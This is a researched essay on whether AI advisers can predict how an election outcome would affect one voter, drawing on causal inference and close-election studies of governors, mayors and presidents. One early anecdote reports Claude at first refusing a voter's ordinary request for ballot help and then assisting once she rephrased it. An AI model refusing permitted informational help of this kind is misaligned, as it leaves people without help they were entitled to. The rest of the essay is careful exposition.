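# Can AI advisors forecast how an election outcome would affect an individual voter?

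## What would an AI be claiming if it said you will be better off under one party?

A personal election forecast is a prediction of how an election result would affect one voter, such as "if party A wins, you will be better off." Politicians have long made such predictions to whole electorates. An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could make one to a single person, using whatever that person has typed in about wages, rent, children or illness. Economists, political scientists and statisticians have studied most parts of such a prediction, usually without chatbots in mind. Whether anyone could know the prediction is right depends first on what it means, and "if party A wins, you will be better off" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

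### Voters who ask a chatbot

In 2026 a fair number of voters went through their ballots with a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going over the midterm races with ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor of Los Angeles, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to pick. Claude refused at first. When she asked instead for progressive groups' guides and tactical options, it gave her links, a description of each race and a recommendation for mayor. The attraction is mostly the time saved. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter also in the Inquirer story, had spent about twenty hours researching his previous ballot and spent one hour on this one.

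Estimates of how many people ask chatbots for voting advice depend heavily on the question a pollster asks. In a survey the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% of respondents had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. The share was 13% among those aged 16 to 24, while 71% of the whole sample had never used one for anything to do with the election. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) asked 2,137 UK adults a similar question and found that 4.5% had used AI to help decide a vote and 14.1% were open to doing so. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) found that one respondent in ten was likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or issues.

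In the UK, 20% of adults had used a chatbot or AI search for information on the May 2026 elections, according to polling for the think tank Demos reported by Local Government Lawyer (2026). *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) puts the figure for the 2024 general election at up to 13% of eligible voters, but the questions differ enough that these figures only suggest a rise. In the United States, 15% of the registered voters in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Americans are warier of using one to help choose a candidate, with 63% of adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) not comfortable doing so.

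These surveys count people who wanted information or help with a choice. They don't measure how many people asked how an election result would affect them.

### Advice that matches and advice that predicts

Most of the voters in these stories wanted to know which candidate shared their outlook. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which ones were closest to his values. This kind of matching advice is older than chatbots. Voting advice applications are websites that ask users for their views on a list of issues and rank the parties by agreement. One of them, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, had over 21 million users in 2021, according to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), a Free Systems essay by Andy Hall of Stanford's business school.

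Matching has a definite formula. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, score the agreement between a voter and a party, which political scientists call congruence, as follows:

C(j) = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on the same scale, and wᵢ is how much the voter cares about the issue. The German survey covers three issues (taxes against social spending, immigration, and climate against growth), with positions from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero, and every disagreement lowers it.

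Suppose a voter is at 8 on taxes and spending (importance 5), 6 on immigration (importance 2) and 3 on climate (importance 4). Party A is at 7, 4 and 5 on these issues, so it scores −(5×1 + 2×2 + 4×2) = −17. Party B is at 4, 6 and 3. It matches her exactly on immigration and climate but scores −(5×4) = −20, because it is far from her on taxes and spending, the issue she cares about most. The advice is to vote for A because it has the higher score.

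This calculation doesn't depend on anything that happens after the election. A high earner who favours higher taxes is correctly matched with the party that would raise her own tax bill. If Party A won and then dropped its programme, the match would still have been correct, because it concerned the positions A held during the campaign. This makes matching advice comparatively easy to grade, and researchers have graded chatbots on it.

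Hall wants more from an AI adviser than this. He thinks a voter who asks whom to vote for is asking which candidate "actually delivers", so the adviser should compare campaign claims with voting records and with the evidence on the policies. This is better than repeating slogans, and it comes closer to the other kind of advice, which concerns consequences. But a particular voter can end up richer or poorer whether or not a party keeps its promises. "If A wins, you will be better off" is a claim about her life, so information about party positions can't settle it.

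### Better off in what, by when, and compared with what

The phrase "better off" has three blanks in it, and an answer that does not fill them cannot be right or wrong.

The claim depends partly on which outcomes are counted. Income is the usual choice because it comes in a single unit, but a voter may care as much about how long she waits for an operation, whether her street is safe, or whether the country is governed in a way she can respect. Suppose A's victory would add 1,000 a year to her income and two months to her wait for surgery. There is no fact about whether she would be better off until somebody decides how much money a month of waiting is worth. In the matching formula, the voter supplies these weights. A chatbot that answers "better off" has either considered only one outcome or chosen the weights itself. Hall's rule that advisers should take the user's values as declared and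 never infer them applies here with some force.

A voter may care about issues that don't affect her own life. Johnson, in the NPR story, usually votes Republican but described himself to ChatGPT as "left" on immigrants and refugees, and he wanted to know where the Senate candidates stood. A perfect forecast of his own income would not have helped him with that. Self-interest is only one reason to vote, and for some people a minor one, so even a correct forecast would not settle how to vote.

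Whether a voter is better off also depends on the date at which the effect is measured. A tax cut funded by borrowing might give a household 500 a year for four years, then leave it paying 300 a year more than it otherwise would have for the next ten. The household would be 2,000 ahead at the next election and, before any allowance for interest, 1,000 behind ten years later.

The comparison causes the most trouble because people often leave it unstated. Suppose a voter earns 40,000 a year now, and by the end of the next term would earn 41,000 if party A won or 42,000 if party B won. "If A wins, you will be better off than you are today" is true, but "You will be better off if A wins than if B wins" is false. The reverse can also happen. If a recession is coming, she might earn 38,000 under A and 36,000 under B, so A's victory would leave her worse off than today but better off than B's would.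 In both cases, someone deciding between A and B needs to compare the two outcomes with each other, not with today's income.

An answer from Claude shows how easily a comparison with today gets mixed up with a comparison between the possible outcomes of a vote. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks for advice on a California ballot measure that would extend an existing property tax of $48 a year per parcel for nine more years to fund community colleges. One of Claude's arguments for a yes vote was that the owner's tax bill would not change. That is true compared with today, but the tax would lapse if the measure failed, so passing it costs the owner $48 a year, or $432 in all. Claude's final recommendation was a weak yes, because $48 a year is little money for a real local benefit, the tax is not new, community colleges are valuable, their management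 has improved, and the measure had no organised opposition. Although Claude had the exact cost to the household, that cost was only one of several considerations.

### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians write Y(A) for the outcome a given voter would have if A won, and Y(B) for the outcome the same voter would have if B won. These are the voter's potential outcomes. The individual effect of A winning rather than B is the difference Y(A) − Y(B). For the voter in the example, it is 41,000 − 42,000 = −1,000, and her present income is not part of the calculation.

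The standard statement of this model is the statistician Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which developed earlier work by Donald Rubin. Holland stressed that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". He also named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. If A wins, the voter can look up Y(A) on her payslip, but she cannot observe the counterfactual Y(B), the outcome that would have occurred had B won.

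Medicine has the same difficulty. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one year with a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see the four years and never learn about the one. Before she is treated they see neither outcome, and a voter during a campaign is in the same position. After the election, the voter can see how she fares under the winning party, but never how she would have fared under the other.

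Holland did not conclude that causes are unknowable. He described two ways around the problem, and both meet obstacles in an election.

What he called the scientific solution assumes that the result of a treatment does not depend on when it happens, and that an earlier treatment does not affect the result of a later one. If you flick a light switch on and off, you can be fairly sure what it does, because little else in the room changes between flicks. Anyone who compares her income in four years under B with her income in the next four under A is making the same assumptions about governments. But the world economy will have changed, she will be four years older, and A will have inherited B's laws and debts.

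The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect on a group instead of the effect on an individual. The average effect is the mean of Y(A) − Y(B) over many people, which equals the mean of Y(A) minus the mean of Y(B). The two means can therefore come from different people, some living under A and others under B. Drug trials work this way. But after a national election, every voter in the country lives under the same winner, so there is no data for one of the two means. Researchers have to find the other group in different states or cities, or at different times, and then argue that the people in it are comparable.

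A forecast can be accurate and still be a poor guide to voting. Suppose party A tends to win when an economic recovery is already under way, so incomes rise after most of its victories. A chatbot that had picked up this pattern could say "if A wins, your income will probably rise" and usually be right. This is a conditional forecast, an estimate that applies only if a stated event happens. But if incomes would have risen just as much under party B, A's victory has no effect on them, and the forecast gives the voter no reason to choose A. To be useful, the adviser needs a forecast for each winner, and the difference between the two must reflect the effects of the winners themselves, not the circumstances that brought them to power.

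### Three claims in one sentence

A chatbot that tells a voter she will be better off under party A could be making any of three claims, which require very different amounts of knowledge to support.

The most modest claim is about tax and benefit rules, for example that your household would pay 600 a year less under party A's published plan than under party B's. Household calculators already do this kind of arithmetic on a described household. The claim can be correct before anyone has voted, because it concerns the plans and not whether A would pass its plan unchanged.

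An AI could go further and claim that people like you end up, on average, 300 a year better off when A wins than when B wins. This claim covers what parties do in office as well as what they publish. It relies on Holland's statistical solution, so it requires the work of finding a fair comparison, and it also requires deciding who counts as "people like you". An average gain of 300 could also mean that half the group gains 2,000 and the other half loses 1,400.

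The most ambitious claim, and the one the sentence seems to make, is that you, with your job, your health and your landlord, will be better off overall if A wins than if B wins, even counting the effects of decisions that neither party has thought of yet. This is a claim about the election's effect on one person, and nobody will ever observe how that person would have fared if the other party had won.

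In conversation, the three claims sound nearly the same. "You would be 600 a year better off under A" is a natural way to report a tax calculation, but a listener could easily take it as a forecast of her overall finances that accounts for wages, interest rates and rent.

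## What do close state and city elections show about the effect of the winning party?

Holland's statistical solution requires comparable groups of people living under different parties. American states and cities are a natural place to look for them, because in any given year some have Democratic governors or mayors and others have Republican ones, while all have the same president and interest rate. For about two decades, political scientists and economists have used these governments to estimate what a party's victory changes.

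### Why the raw comparison misleads

*Noisy Retrospection* (Dynes and Holbein, 2020) begins by comparing US states according to which party held the governor's office, the lower chamber of the legislature, the upper chamber, or all three. It uses 28 measures of how a state was faring, including income, unemployment, murder, school attendance, divorce and carbon emissions. Of the 112 comparisons, 69 (61.6%) showed a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. States where Democrats held all three had lower incomes, higher unemployment, more murders, lower turnout and fewer residents with a high school diploma.

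An advisor would be wrong to infer from these figures that a voter would be poorer under the Democrats. Democrats governed most of the South for much of the twentieth century, and the South was poorer than the rest of the country for reasons that predate those governments. The economy can also affect which party governs, because voters tend to throw out governors in bad times, and whoever replaces them takes over a weak economy. Because the two groups of states differ in other ways, the gap between them is not the average effect of the winning party.

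### Elections that could have gone either way

Close elections offer a way around this. A state that elects a Democrat by thirty points is very different from one that elects a Republican by thirty points, but a state that elects a Democrat by 0.2 points may be much like one that elects a Republican by 0.2 points. Rain in one large city might have changed either of the close results. A close-election comparison, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design, treats the winner of such races as nearly random.

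For each election the researcher records the victory margin X, say the Democrat's vote share minus the Republican's, so that X is positive where the Democrat won and negative where the Republican did. The cutoff is zero. She then plots a later outcome Y, such as unemployment three years on, against the margin. She fits one line to the elections just below zero and another to the elections just above it. Unemployment may well rise or fall with the margin, since strongly Democratic places differ from mildly Democratic ones, but it should do so gradually. If the two lines fail to meet at zero, the likeliest reason is the one thing that changes abruptly there, which is who won. The simple equation for this is:

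Y = α + β·win + τ·X + ρ·(X × win) + ε

"Win" is 1 if the Democrat won and 0 if not. α is the height of the Republican side's line at the cutoff, τ is the slope of that line, ρ allows the slope to differ on the Democratic side, and ε stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The main number of interest is β, the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. If the lines reach the cutoff at 5.2% unemployment on the Republican side and 5.0% on the Democratic side, β is −0.2 percentage points. *Religious Mayors, School Appointments, and Teenage Pregnancy* (2026) applies this equation, with some extra controls, to municipalities where a Pentecostal party narrowly won or lost.

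Snyder, Folke and Hirano (2015) showed in *Partisan Imbalance in Regression Discontinuity Studies Based on Electoral Thresholds* that simply comparing the averages for narrow winners and narrow losers can mislead, even when nobody has tampered with anything. Places that Democrats win by two points are on the whole a little more Democratic than places they lose by two points, so the comparison also picks up other differences that go with being more Democratic. Fitting a line on each side of zero removes most of this bias. Researchers must also choose how far from zero to go, since a wider band takes in more elections but less similar ones.

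The method depends on nobody being able to control the last few votes. If one party's officials could always find another three hundred ballots when the count was tight, the places that party narrowly won would be those where it had a powerful political machine, and they would differ from the places it narrowly lost in more than the result. Caughey and Sekhon (2011) raised this worry about the US House of Representatives in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, where they found that narrow winners and narrow losers did differ.

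Eggers, Fowler and colleagues (2015), in *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, then checked whether the House was typical. They gathered 41,124 races decided by ten points or less, from 20 electoral settings in 10 countries, and ran a placebo test that compared how often narrow winners and narrow losers had already held the seat. Winning today cannot cause a party to have won last time, so a large gap would mean that something besides luck is deciding close races. The House after 1945 had such a gap. Democrats had won the previous election in almost 60% of the 59 races they won by less than half a point, but in only 25% of the 54 they lost by less than half a point. No other setting showed the pattern, and none of the 96 tests on elections outside the United States gave a significant result.

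Eggers and his colleagues suspect that even the House result is due to chance. To narrowly win a race on purpose, a campaign would have to predict its vote share to within about a quarter of a point, and campaign workers surveyed in 2012 were off by about eight points on average. They concede that another kind of candidate might have an edge elsewhere, which a test of incumbents would miss. The evidence on American mayors was also limited, with only 51 races within one point. Still, the assumption is reasonable to work with because it holds in so many places, including the governors' and legislative races that matter here.

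### What happened when states changed hands

Dynes and Holbein used close elections as their second line of evidence. For the main one they used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that switched party with the change over the same years in states that did not. If unemployment fell by 1.0 point in states that went from Republican to Democratic control, and by 0.8 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the switch is −0.2 points. Their preferred version is:

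O(s,t) = β₀ + β₁·D(s,t) + α(t) + γ(s) + γ(s)·t + ε(s,t)

O(s,t) is the outcome in state s in year t, and D(s,t) is 1 if Democrats are in control. The term α(t) removes shocks common to all states in a given year, such as a recession, γ(s) removes permanent differences between states, and γ(s)·t gives each state its own straight-line trend. β₁ is the effect of Democratic control after these adjustments. The model includes the trends because a simpler version without them failed a placebo test, with 12% of outcomes differing significantly in the year before the party took over. Adding the trends reduced that share to 4.8%, about what chance would produce.

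The data run from 1960 to 2016 and cover 47 outcomes, of which 28 have long enough records for the main tests. Those tests separately estimate the effect of party control of the governorship, the lower chamber and the upper chamber on each of the 28 outcomes four years on, which makes 84 estimates. Only two were statistically significant, those for unemployment under a Democratic lower chamber and population growth under a Democratic governor, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The average effect was 0.8% of a standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of an outcome. Unified control of all three had an average effect of 0.9% of an SD, and none of its estimates were significant.

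The average slightly understates the size of the estimates because positive and negative ones offset each other. The smallest effect the study could have detected matters more. In a typical test, the detectable range ran from about −5.5% to 6.7% of an SD, so a real effect within that range could have gone unnoticed. Suppose income per person has an SD of 8,000 dollars across the states and years compared. Then 0.8% of an SD is 64 dollars a year, which would hardly sway anyone's vote. But 6.7% is 536 dollars a year for each resident, or over 2,000 for a family of four, and the typical test could only just have distinguished that from zero. An effect that is tiny relative to the differences among states can therefore still matter to a household. When Dynes and Holbein looked at changes in the outcomes instead of their levels, the range narrowed to between −1.9% and 2.6%.

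The close-election tests also suggest small effects. Of 84 estimates, 5 were significant, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and only one (health care spending under a Democratic upper chamber) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The average jump was 0.5% of an SD. These tests are better protected against bias than the other method, but they are less precise because they draw most of their information from the few elections near the cutoff. In about 95% of the tests, Dynes and Holbein could rule out an effect as large as 36% of an SD, or 2,880 dollars a head in the example above, so the tests alone are weak evidence that effects are small. The case for small effects rests on their agreement with the more precise method.

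Across more than 18,500 variations of the analysis, 4.7% of the estimates were statistically significant, close to the 5% expected by chance if party control had no effect.

### Is four years long enough?

Dynes and Holbein chose a horizon of two to four years because that is how long American voters have before they must judge a state government. That may be too short to show what an election will do for an individual voter. If a party improves the schools, for example, the first pupils to benefit may not reach the labour market for a decade. Dynes and Holbein also looked up to eight years ahead and found an average effect of 0.7% of an SD, but they advise caution because control will often have changed hands in the meantime. Since an agenda may need several sessions to pass, they also tested whether it mattered how long Democrats had held unified control. About 16 more years of control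 moved the outcomes by an average of 0.09% of an SD over the following four years. This helps address the concern about slow effects, but states that keep one party in power for decades are the least like other states, which makes them harder to compare.

Including state trends in the model can also hide slow effects. If a party's policies added 0.3% a year to a state's income for as long as it governed, a model that gives each state its own straight-line trend would attribute part of that gradual rise to the trend. The model is good at detecting sharp departures from a trend but poor at detecting a party's effect on the trend itself. However, Dynes and Holbein report that versions without state trends gave very similar results, and their close-election tests don't include such trends. So I don't think the objection overturns the finding, but the evidence on slow effects is weaker than "82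 out of 84" makes it sound.

### Parties do change policy

The parties still govern differently. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu (2017), in *Incremental Democracy*, used nearly 150 policies on welfare, taxes, labour law, abortion, guns and other issues to score how liberal each state's policies were in each year from 1936 to 2014. Their close-election comparisons showed that electing Democrats made state policy more liberal, and that this effect had roughly doubled in recent decades. The effect of a Democratic governor was close to zero until the 1970s.

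Even the larger recent effect is modest. Caughey and colleagues estimate that electing a Democratic governor instead of a Republican adds one or two dollars a month to welfare payments per recipient and raises the share of state policies that are liberal by about half a percentage point. The effect stops growing after the governor's second year. A narrow Democratic majority in a state's lower chamber shifts policy in its first year, but the shift disappears by the fourth. One reason these effects stay small may be that the party that wins the governor's office usually loses seats in the next legislative election.

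Unemployment and murder rates barely respond to a change of party, perhaps because policy changes so little. Dynes and Holbein suggest this explanation, and also that policies take time to work. They add that rival programmes can have similar results. For example, Republicans who restrict abortion clinics and Democrats who widen access to birth control may both bring the abortion rate down.

The averages may understate what is at stake in some elections. A scale that combines 150 policies can hide a large change in three or four of them. After Republicans won full control of North Carolina's government in 2012, they cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax, flattened the income tax and tightened the rules on abortion. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach argues that gridlock in Washington has moved much of American policymaking to the states, which would make state elections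 matter more than they used to. Dynes and Holbein found that party effects on outcomes had not grown over time, but their data stop in 2016.

An AI adviser has better grounds for predicting a party's policies, such as a cut to unemployment insurance, than for predicting how those policies will affect statewide outcomes, such as the unemployment rate. Someone about to lose her job cares about the cut whether or not it measurably changes the state's averages.

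### Mayors, crime and housing

*The partisanship of mayors has no detectable effect on police spending* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used 3,254 elections between 1990 and 2021, in 398 cities of at least 75,000 people, to test politicians' frequent claim that the other party's mayors are to blame for crime. In the raw figures, cities with Democratic mayors recorded 6.93 crimes per 100 residents a year, against 5.73 in cities with Republican mayors, which seems to support the claim when it is made about Democrats. Cities with Democratic mayors also had more police, with 222 officers per 100,000 residents against 171, which does not fit well with the idea that Democrats neglect policing.

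The team used three designs. The first used close elections to compare the change in each outcome between the election year and three years later. The second matched cities that switched to a Democratic mayor with cities that had similar political and crime histories but did not switch. The third used the years without a Democratic mayor to predict what would have happened in the other years without one, and compared the prediction with what actually happened.

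None of the three designs found a detectable effect on the number of police, police spending, crime, arrests or the share of crimes that end in an arrest. The close-election estimate for crime rules out an increase of more than 0.32 crimes per 100 residents, about a quarter of the raw gap. The test had an 87% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation on crime, but only a 70% chance for arrests, so it could have missed a fairly large effect on arrests. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues also note that some of the matched comparisons failed their placebo tests. They found hints that Democratic mayors lower the Black share of arrests and raise the Black share of officers, but these were not consistent across the designs.

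City spending does seem to change with the mayor's party. *Mayoral Partisanship and the Size of Municipal Government* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw, 2015) examined nearly 1,000 elections over 60 years and found that Democratic mayors spend more than Republican ones, with much of the extra money going to roads, housing and libraries.

Researchers disagree about whether the winning party affects housing construction. De Benedictis-Kessner, Jones and Warshaw (2025), in *How Partisanship in Cities Influences Housing Policy*, found that electing a Democratic mayor leads to more apartment building, mostly in cities where the council has less power over land use. *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also uses close mayoral races and finds no effect on either apartments or single-family homes. The two teams asked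 nearly the same question with the same kind of design but got different answers, which suggests that results near the limit of what the data can detect depend on choices about data and method. A forecaster who had seen only one of the papers would sound more confident than the evidence allows.

Some recent work does find effects on incomes. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2025) examines the full distribution of family incomes in each state, while earlier work mostly used state averages. It links party control of the governor's office to lower pre-tax incomes among better-off families and a narrower income distribution. A state's average income can stay the same while its top incomes change, so averages alone may be a poor basis for forecasting effects on particular groups.

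Outside the United States, *PLRD* (2025) re-estimates a well-known comparison from Turkey's 1994 mayoral elections. Young women's educational attainment was about 3% higher in municipalities that an Islamic party barely won than in those it barely lost. A forecaster relying on the party's label could easily have predicted the opposite. Close national elections are much rarer. *Electoral Turnovers* compares them across countries and finds that replacing the incumbents improves several measures of performance, but it estimates the effect of a change of government, not of a particular party winning.

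*Local Partisan Polarization* (2026) surveys research on American cities, and many of the studies found that party has only modest effects on policy outcomes. But the influence of national party politics on cities may be growing.

### Who wins a close race?

Marshall (2022), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, proved that candidates in close elections generally differ in more than their party, even if chance decides the winner. Suppose that voters in a group of districts lean Democratic by four points, other things being equal. A Republican who ties there must have made up the four points somehow, and one way is to be better at the job. So across many such ties, the Republicans will on average be abler than their opponents.

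Now suppose that Democratic policies would create 500 more jobs in each district than Republican policies, and that the Republicans' greater ability would add 300 jobs. A close-election comparison will show a Democratic advantage of 200. That is the correct effect of a Democrat winning, but it understates the effect of Democratic policies by 300 jobs. Marshall calls the qualities that keep such races close "compensating differentials". He shows that the comparison isolates the effect of party only if party doesn't affect how many votes a candidate gets, or if none of the compensating qualities affects the outcome. Neither condition is likely to hold. Of the 126 published articles he reviewed that use the design to study party, gender and other characteristics, 118 did not mention the problem.

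By this argument, the null results don't show that the parties' policies are equally good. The parties could have quite different effects on a state's unemployment rate, and the jump could still be zero if differences between their candidates happened to cancel those effects out. It may well be true, though, that it makes little difference which party wins a close race.

*Seeing Like a District*, a 2025 reply in the journal *Political Analysis*, accepts that close-election comparisons cannot separate a politician's party from everything that comes with it, but argues that researchers should not want to separate them. It is hard to define a counterfactual in which a Republican winner becomes a Democrat but keeps her education, allies and donors, and much easier to define one in which her opponent won, because that nearly happened. If the unit of analysis is the district and not the politician,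 each district has one outcome if its Democrat wins and another if its Republican wins, and a close-election comparison estimates the average difference between these outcomes at the cutoff.

The dispute is partly about which question to ask, and for a voter the reply is more convincing. She cannot choose the Democrat's policies with the Republican's ability. She chooses between two people, each with a party, a record and allies, and wants to know what would follow if one won rather than the other. This is the bundled effect, Y(A) − Y(B), as defined in the previous section. Marshall's point still has some practical relevance for her, though. The published estimates average over hundreds of past pairs of candidates, so if she has good reason to think one of her two candidates is unusually incompetent, the average is a poor guide to her own race.

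Researchers also know the bundled effect only for close races. Hainmueller, Hall and Snyder (2014) note in *Assessing the External Validity of Election RD Estimates* that the estimate applies to a hypothetical district with an exact 50–50 tie. In the mayors study, 89% of the cities had at least one close election, so the results cover most large cities at some point in their history. Generalizing is harder for states, because Dynes and Holbein warn that parties in competitive states may hold back from their more ambitious plans, which would make the measured differences smaller than in a state where one party is safe.

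This limit may matter less to a voter than to a political scientist in states where close races are common. Her vote changes the result only if the race is tied, so the effect at a tie is the one relevant to her decision. But in a state that one party usually wins by twenty points, a tie would mean that something unusual had happened, perhaps a scandal or a split in the dominant party, and the close races in the data would come mostly from states unlike hers. An AI adviser could learn almost nothing from close elections about how she would fare under the party that never wins there.

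## Does the choice of national government change how a country fares?

National governments have more powers than states or cities. They set tariffs, run armies and, in many countries, influence interest rates. The small effects of American governors and mayors therefore don't show that national elections matter little. National elections may matter a good deal, but their effects are much harder to measure.

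### Few elections and large shocks

Governors can be compared within the same year, but the United States has only one president at a time, so comparing presidents means comparing different years, in which much else has changed. There are also few presidents to compare, since only 12 people held the office during the 16 terms between 1949 and 2013. Worldwide, the largest study of close national elections uses 2,488 elections from 201 countries and territories since 1946, or about 12 per country or territory.

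World events make a government's effect on the economy harder to measure. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 and the financial crisis of 2008 hurt most oil-importing economies, whoever governed them. If one party's policies added 0.3 percentage points a year to economic growth, a voter on 40,000 a year whose pay kept pace with the economy would be earning about 480 a year more by the end of a four-year term than under the other party. She would probably want to know that, but average growth in those 16 American terms ranged from under 1% a year to over 6%, which makes an effect of 0.3 points very hard to detect.

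### The growth gap between Democratic and Republican presidents

Blinder and Watson (2016), in *Presidents and the US Economy*, found that from Truman's second term to the end of Obama's first, the American economy grew by an average of 4.33% a year under Democratic presidents and 2.54% under Republican ones. Over a typical four-year term, those rates compound to growth of 18.5% under a Democrat and 10.6% under a Republican. Of the 49 quarters in which the economy was in recession, 41 fell under Republicans.

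To check whether chance could produce such a gap, Blinder and Watson shuffled the party labels. Nine Republican and seven Democratic labels can be assigned to 16 terms in 11,440 ways, and only 146 of them (1.3%) give a gap as large as the real one. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the test doesn't show whether the presidents caused it.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. It was 4.07 points in data that stop after Eisenhower, 2.41 points in data that stop after the first President Bush, and 1.79 points in the full sample. Three more presidential terms have ended since that sample. The margin of error is wide because there are so few terms. By the cautious test that Blinder and Watson describe, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.5 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many terms, or about 256 years of data.

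Blinder and Watson then looked for the cause of the gap. Control of Congress did not explain it, and Democrats did not simply take office when the economy was already poised to grow. Government spending, taxes and interest rates explained none of it either. Fiscal and monetary policy were, if anything, slightly more favourable to growth under Republicans, according to *Why does the economy do better* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper.

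Other events explained more of the gap. Blinder and Watson estimated how growth usually responds to events such as a jump in the price of oil, and then how much growth each party's presidents lost to them. Oil shocks and changes in productivity were the most consistent factors. Defence spending, growth abroad or consumer optimism also contributed, depending on the years covered. Together these factors explain as much as 70% of the gap in some versions of the analysis, but up to 45% remains unexplained in others. The Korean War accounts for part of the gap, since military spending rose under Truman and fell under Eisenhower. Without those two presidential terms, the gap is 1.4 points.

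Luck and policy are hard to separate. Blinder told PBS's *Getting lucky* that higher oil prices under Republican presidents might be bad timing, but that foreign policy might also have played a part, as when the 2003 invasion of Iraq pushed prices up. Productivity could also depend on decisions about regulation or research. Even so, a voter can't assume that oil prices under the next Democratic president will match those of the 1960s.

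National growth is also a poor guide to an individual's pay. Hourly compensation after inflation grew by 1.78% a year under Democrats and 1.43% under Republicans, a difference that is not statistically significant. For someone earning $40,000, the gap would be $140 in the first year. Unemployment differed more clearly, falling by 0.8 points over the average Democratic term and rising by 1.1 points over the average Republican one. If the president's party caused that difference, it would matter far more to someone with an insecure job than to a tenured teacher.

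### Elections that the incumbent barely lost

Researchers can find more cases by pooling countries, which also lets them use close elections, as others have done for governors and mayors. *Electoral Turnovers* (2025), by the economists Benjamin Marx, Vincent Pons and Vincent Rollet, covers presidential and parliamentary elections from 1946 to 2018. Because parties differ from country to country, it compares elections the incumbent side narrowly lost with those it narrowly won.

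An incumbent defeat, or turnover, happens when the governing side's candidate does not come first in votes, or when the largest party in parliament loses that position. In the 2000 American election, Al Gore, the incumbent Democrats' candidate, lost by 0.9 points in the electoral college, so the election counts as a very close turnover. In France in 2007, Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac as president, but both belonged to the same party, so the election counts as a win for the incumbent side.

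For each election, Marx, Pons and Rollet looked at growth in output per person, inflation, unemployment and trade (imports plus exports as a share of the economy). They subtracted each outcome's level in the year before the vote from its average over the four years after it. They divided each change by its standard deviation, reversed the sign for inflation and unemployment so that higher always meant better, and averaged the four into one index.

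A narrow defeat of the incumbent raised this index by 0.27 SD. The effect built up gradually and was largest around the third year. The effects on the four components were very uneven:

| Outcome | Effect of a narrow incumbent defeat | In ordinary units | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.43 SD better | 4.0 points lower | Yes |
| Trade | 0.25 SD higher | 3.4% of GDP higher | Yes |
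| Unemployment | 0.22 SD better | 0.5 points lower | No |
| Growth per person | 0.04 SD higher | 0.2 points higher | No |

Most of the improvement is in inflation and trade. The estimated effect on growth is close to zero but imprecise. The data are compatible with growth more than a percentage point a year slower after a turnover, or about a point and a half faster.

The design passed most of the checks. If incumbents could rig tight races, they would win noticeably more of them than they lost, and Marx, Pons and Rollet found no such excess in the full sample. They did find one among elections that experts had rated as not free and fair, but dropping those elections barely changed the results. They also found no link between a turnover and the state of the economy two years before the vote.

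Other checks gave weaker support. The main estimate uses a broad definition of "close", covering 763 elections decided by up to 13.5 points. Halving that range gives a similar effect of 0.25 SD, but it is no longer statistically significant. The trade result varies by data source. It is 0.25 SD with World Bank data, 0.18 SD with World Trade Organization data, and a statistically insignificant 0.06 SD with a third source.

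### What 0.27 of a standard deviation means for a household

Standard deviations are useful for comparing outcomes measured in different units, and an effect of 0.27 SD is large next to the 0.008 SD that Dynes and Holbein found for party control of American state governments. But a household can't convert 0.27 SD into an amount of money.

One problem is that the index gives equal weight to its four parts. A rise in trade of one SD (about 13.6% of GDP) would cancel out a rise in unemployment of one SD (about 2.4 percentage points), so the index would not change even though people who lost their jobs would probably be worse off.

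Lower inflation also helps some people and hurts others. After four years of 8% inflation, for example, a fixed pension of 10,000 a year buys what 7,350 would have bought at the start. After four years of 4% inflation, it buys what 8,550 would have, so the pensioner is much better off. But a homeowner who owes 100,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage owes more in real terms when inflation is lower, because it shrinks the real value of her debt less. More trade may likewise mean cheaper goods for one family and a closed factory for another.

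The effect of a turnover also varied between countries. It reduced inflation by 0.92 SD where inflation had been above the median before the election, but had practically no effect where inflation was already low. It reduced unemployment by 0.71 SD where unemployment had been high and by 0.04 SD where it had been low. A voter in a country with stable prices and plenty of jobs can therefore expect a much smaller gain than the average. The gain was also smaller, and not statistically significant, in countries where courts and parliaments impose strong checks on the government, although the difference from countries with weaker checks may be due to chance.

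### A case for change and not for a party

Taken at face value, the finding favours the challenger, regardless of either party's programme. If party A governs, the finding favours party B, but if B wins, it will favour A at the next election.

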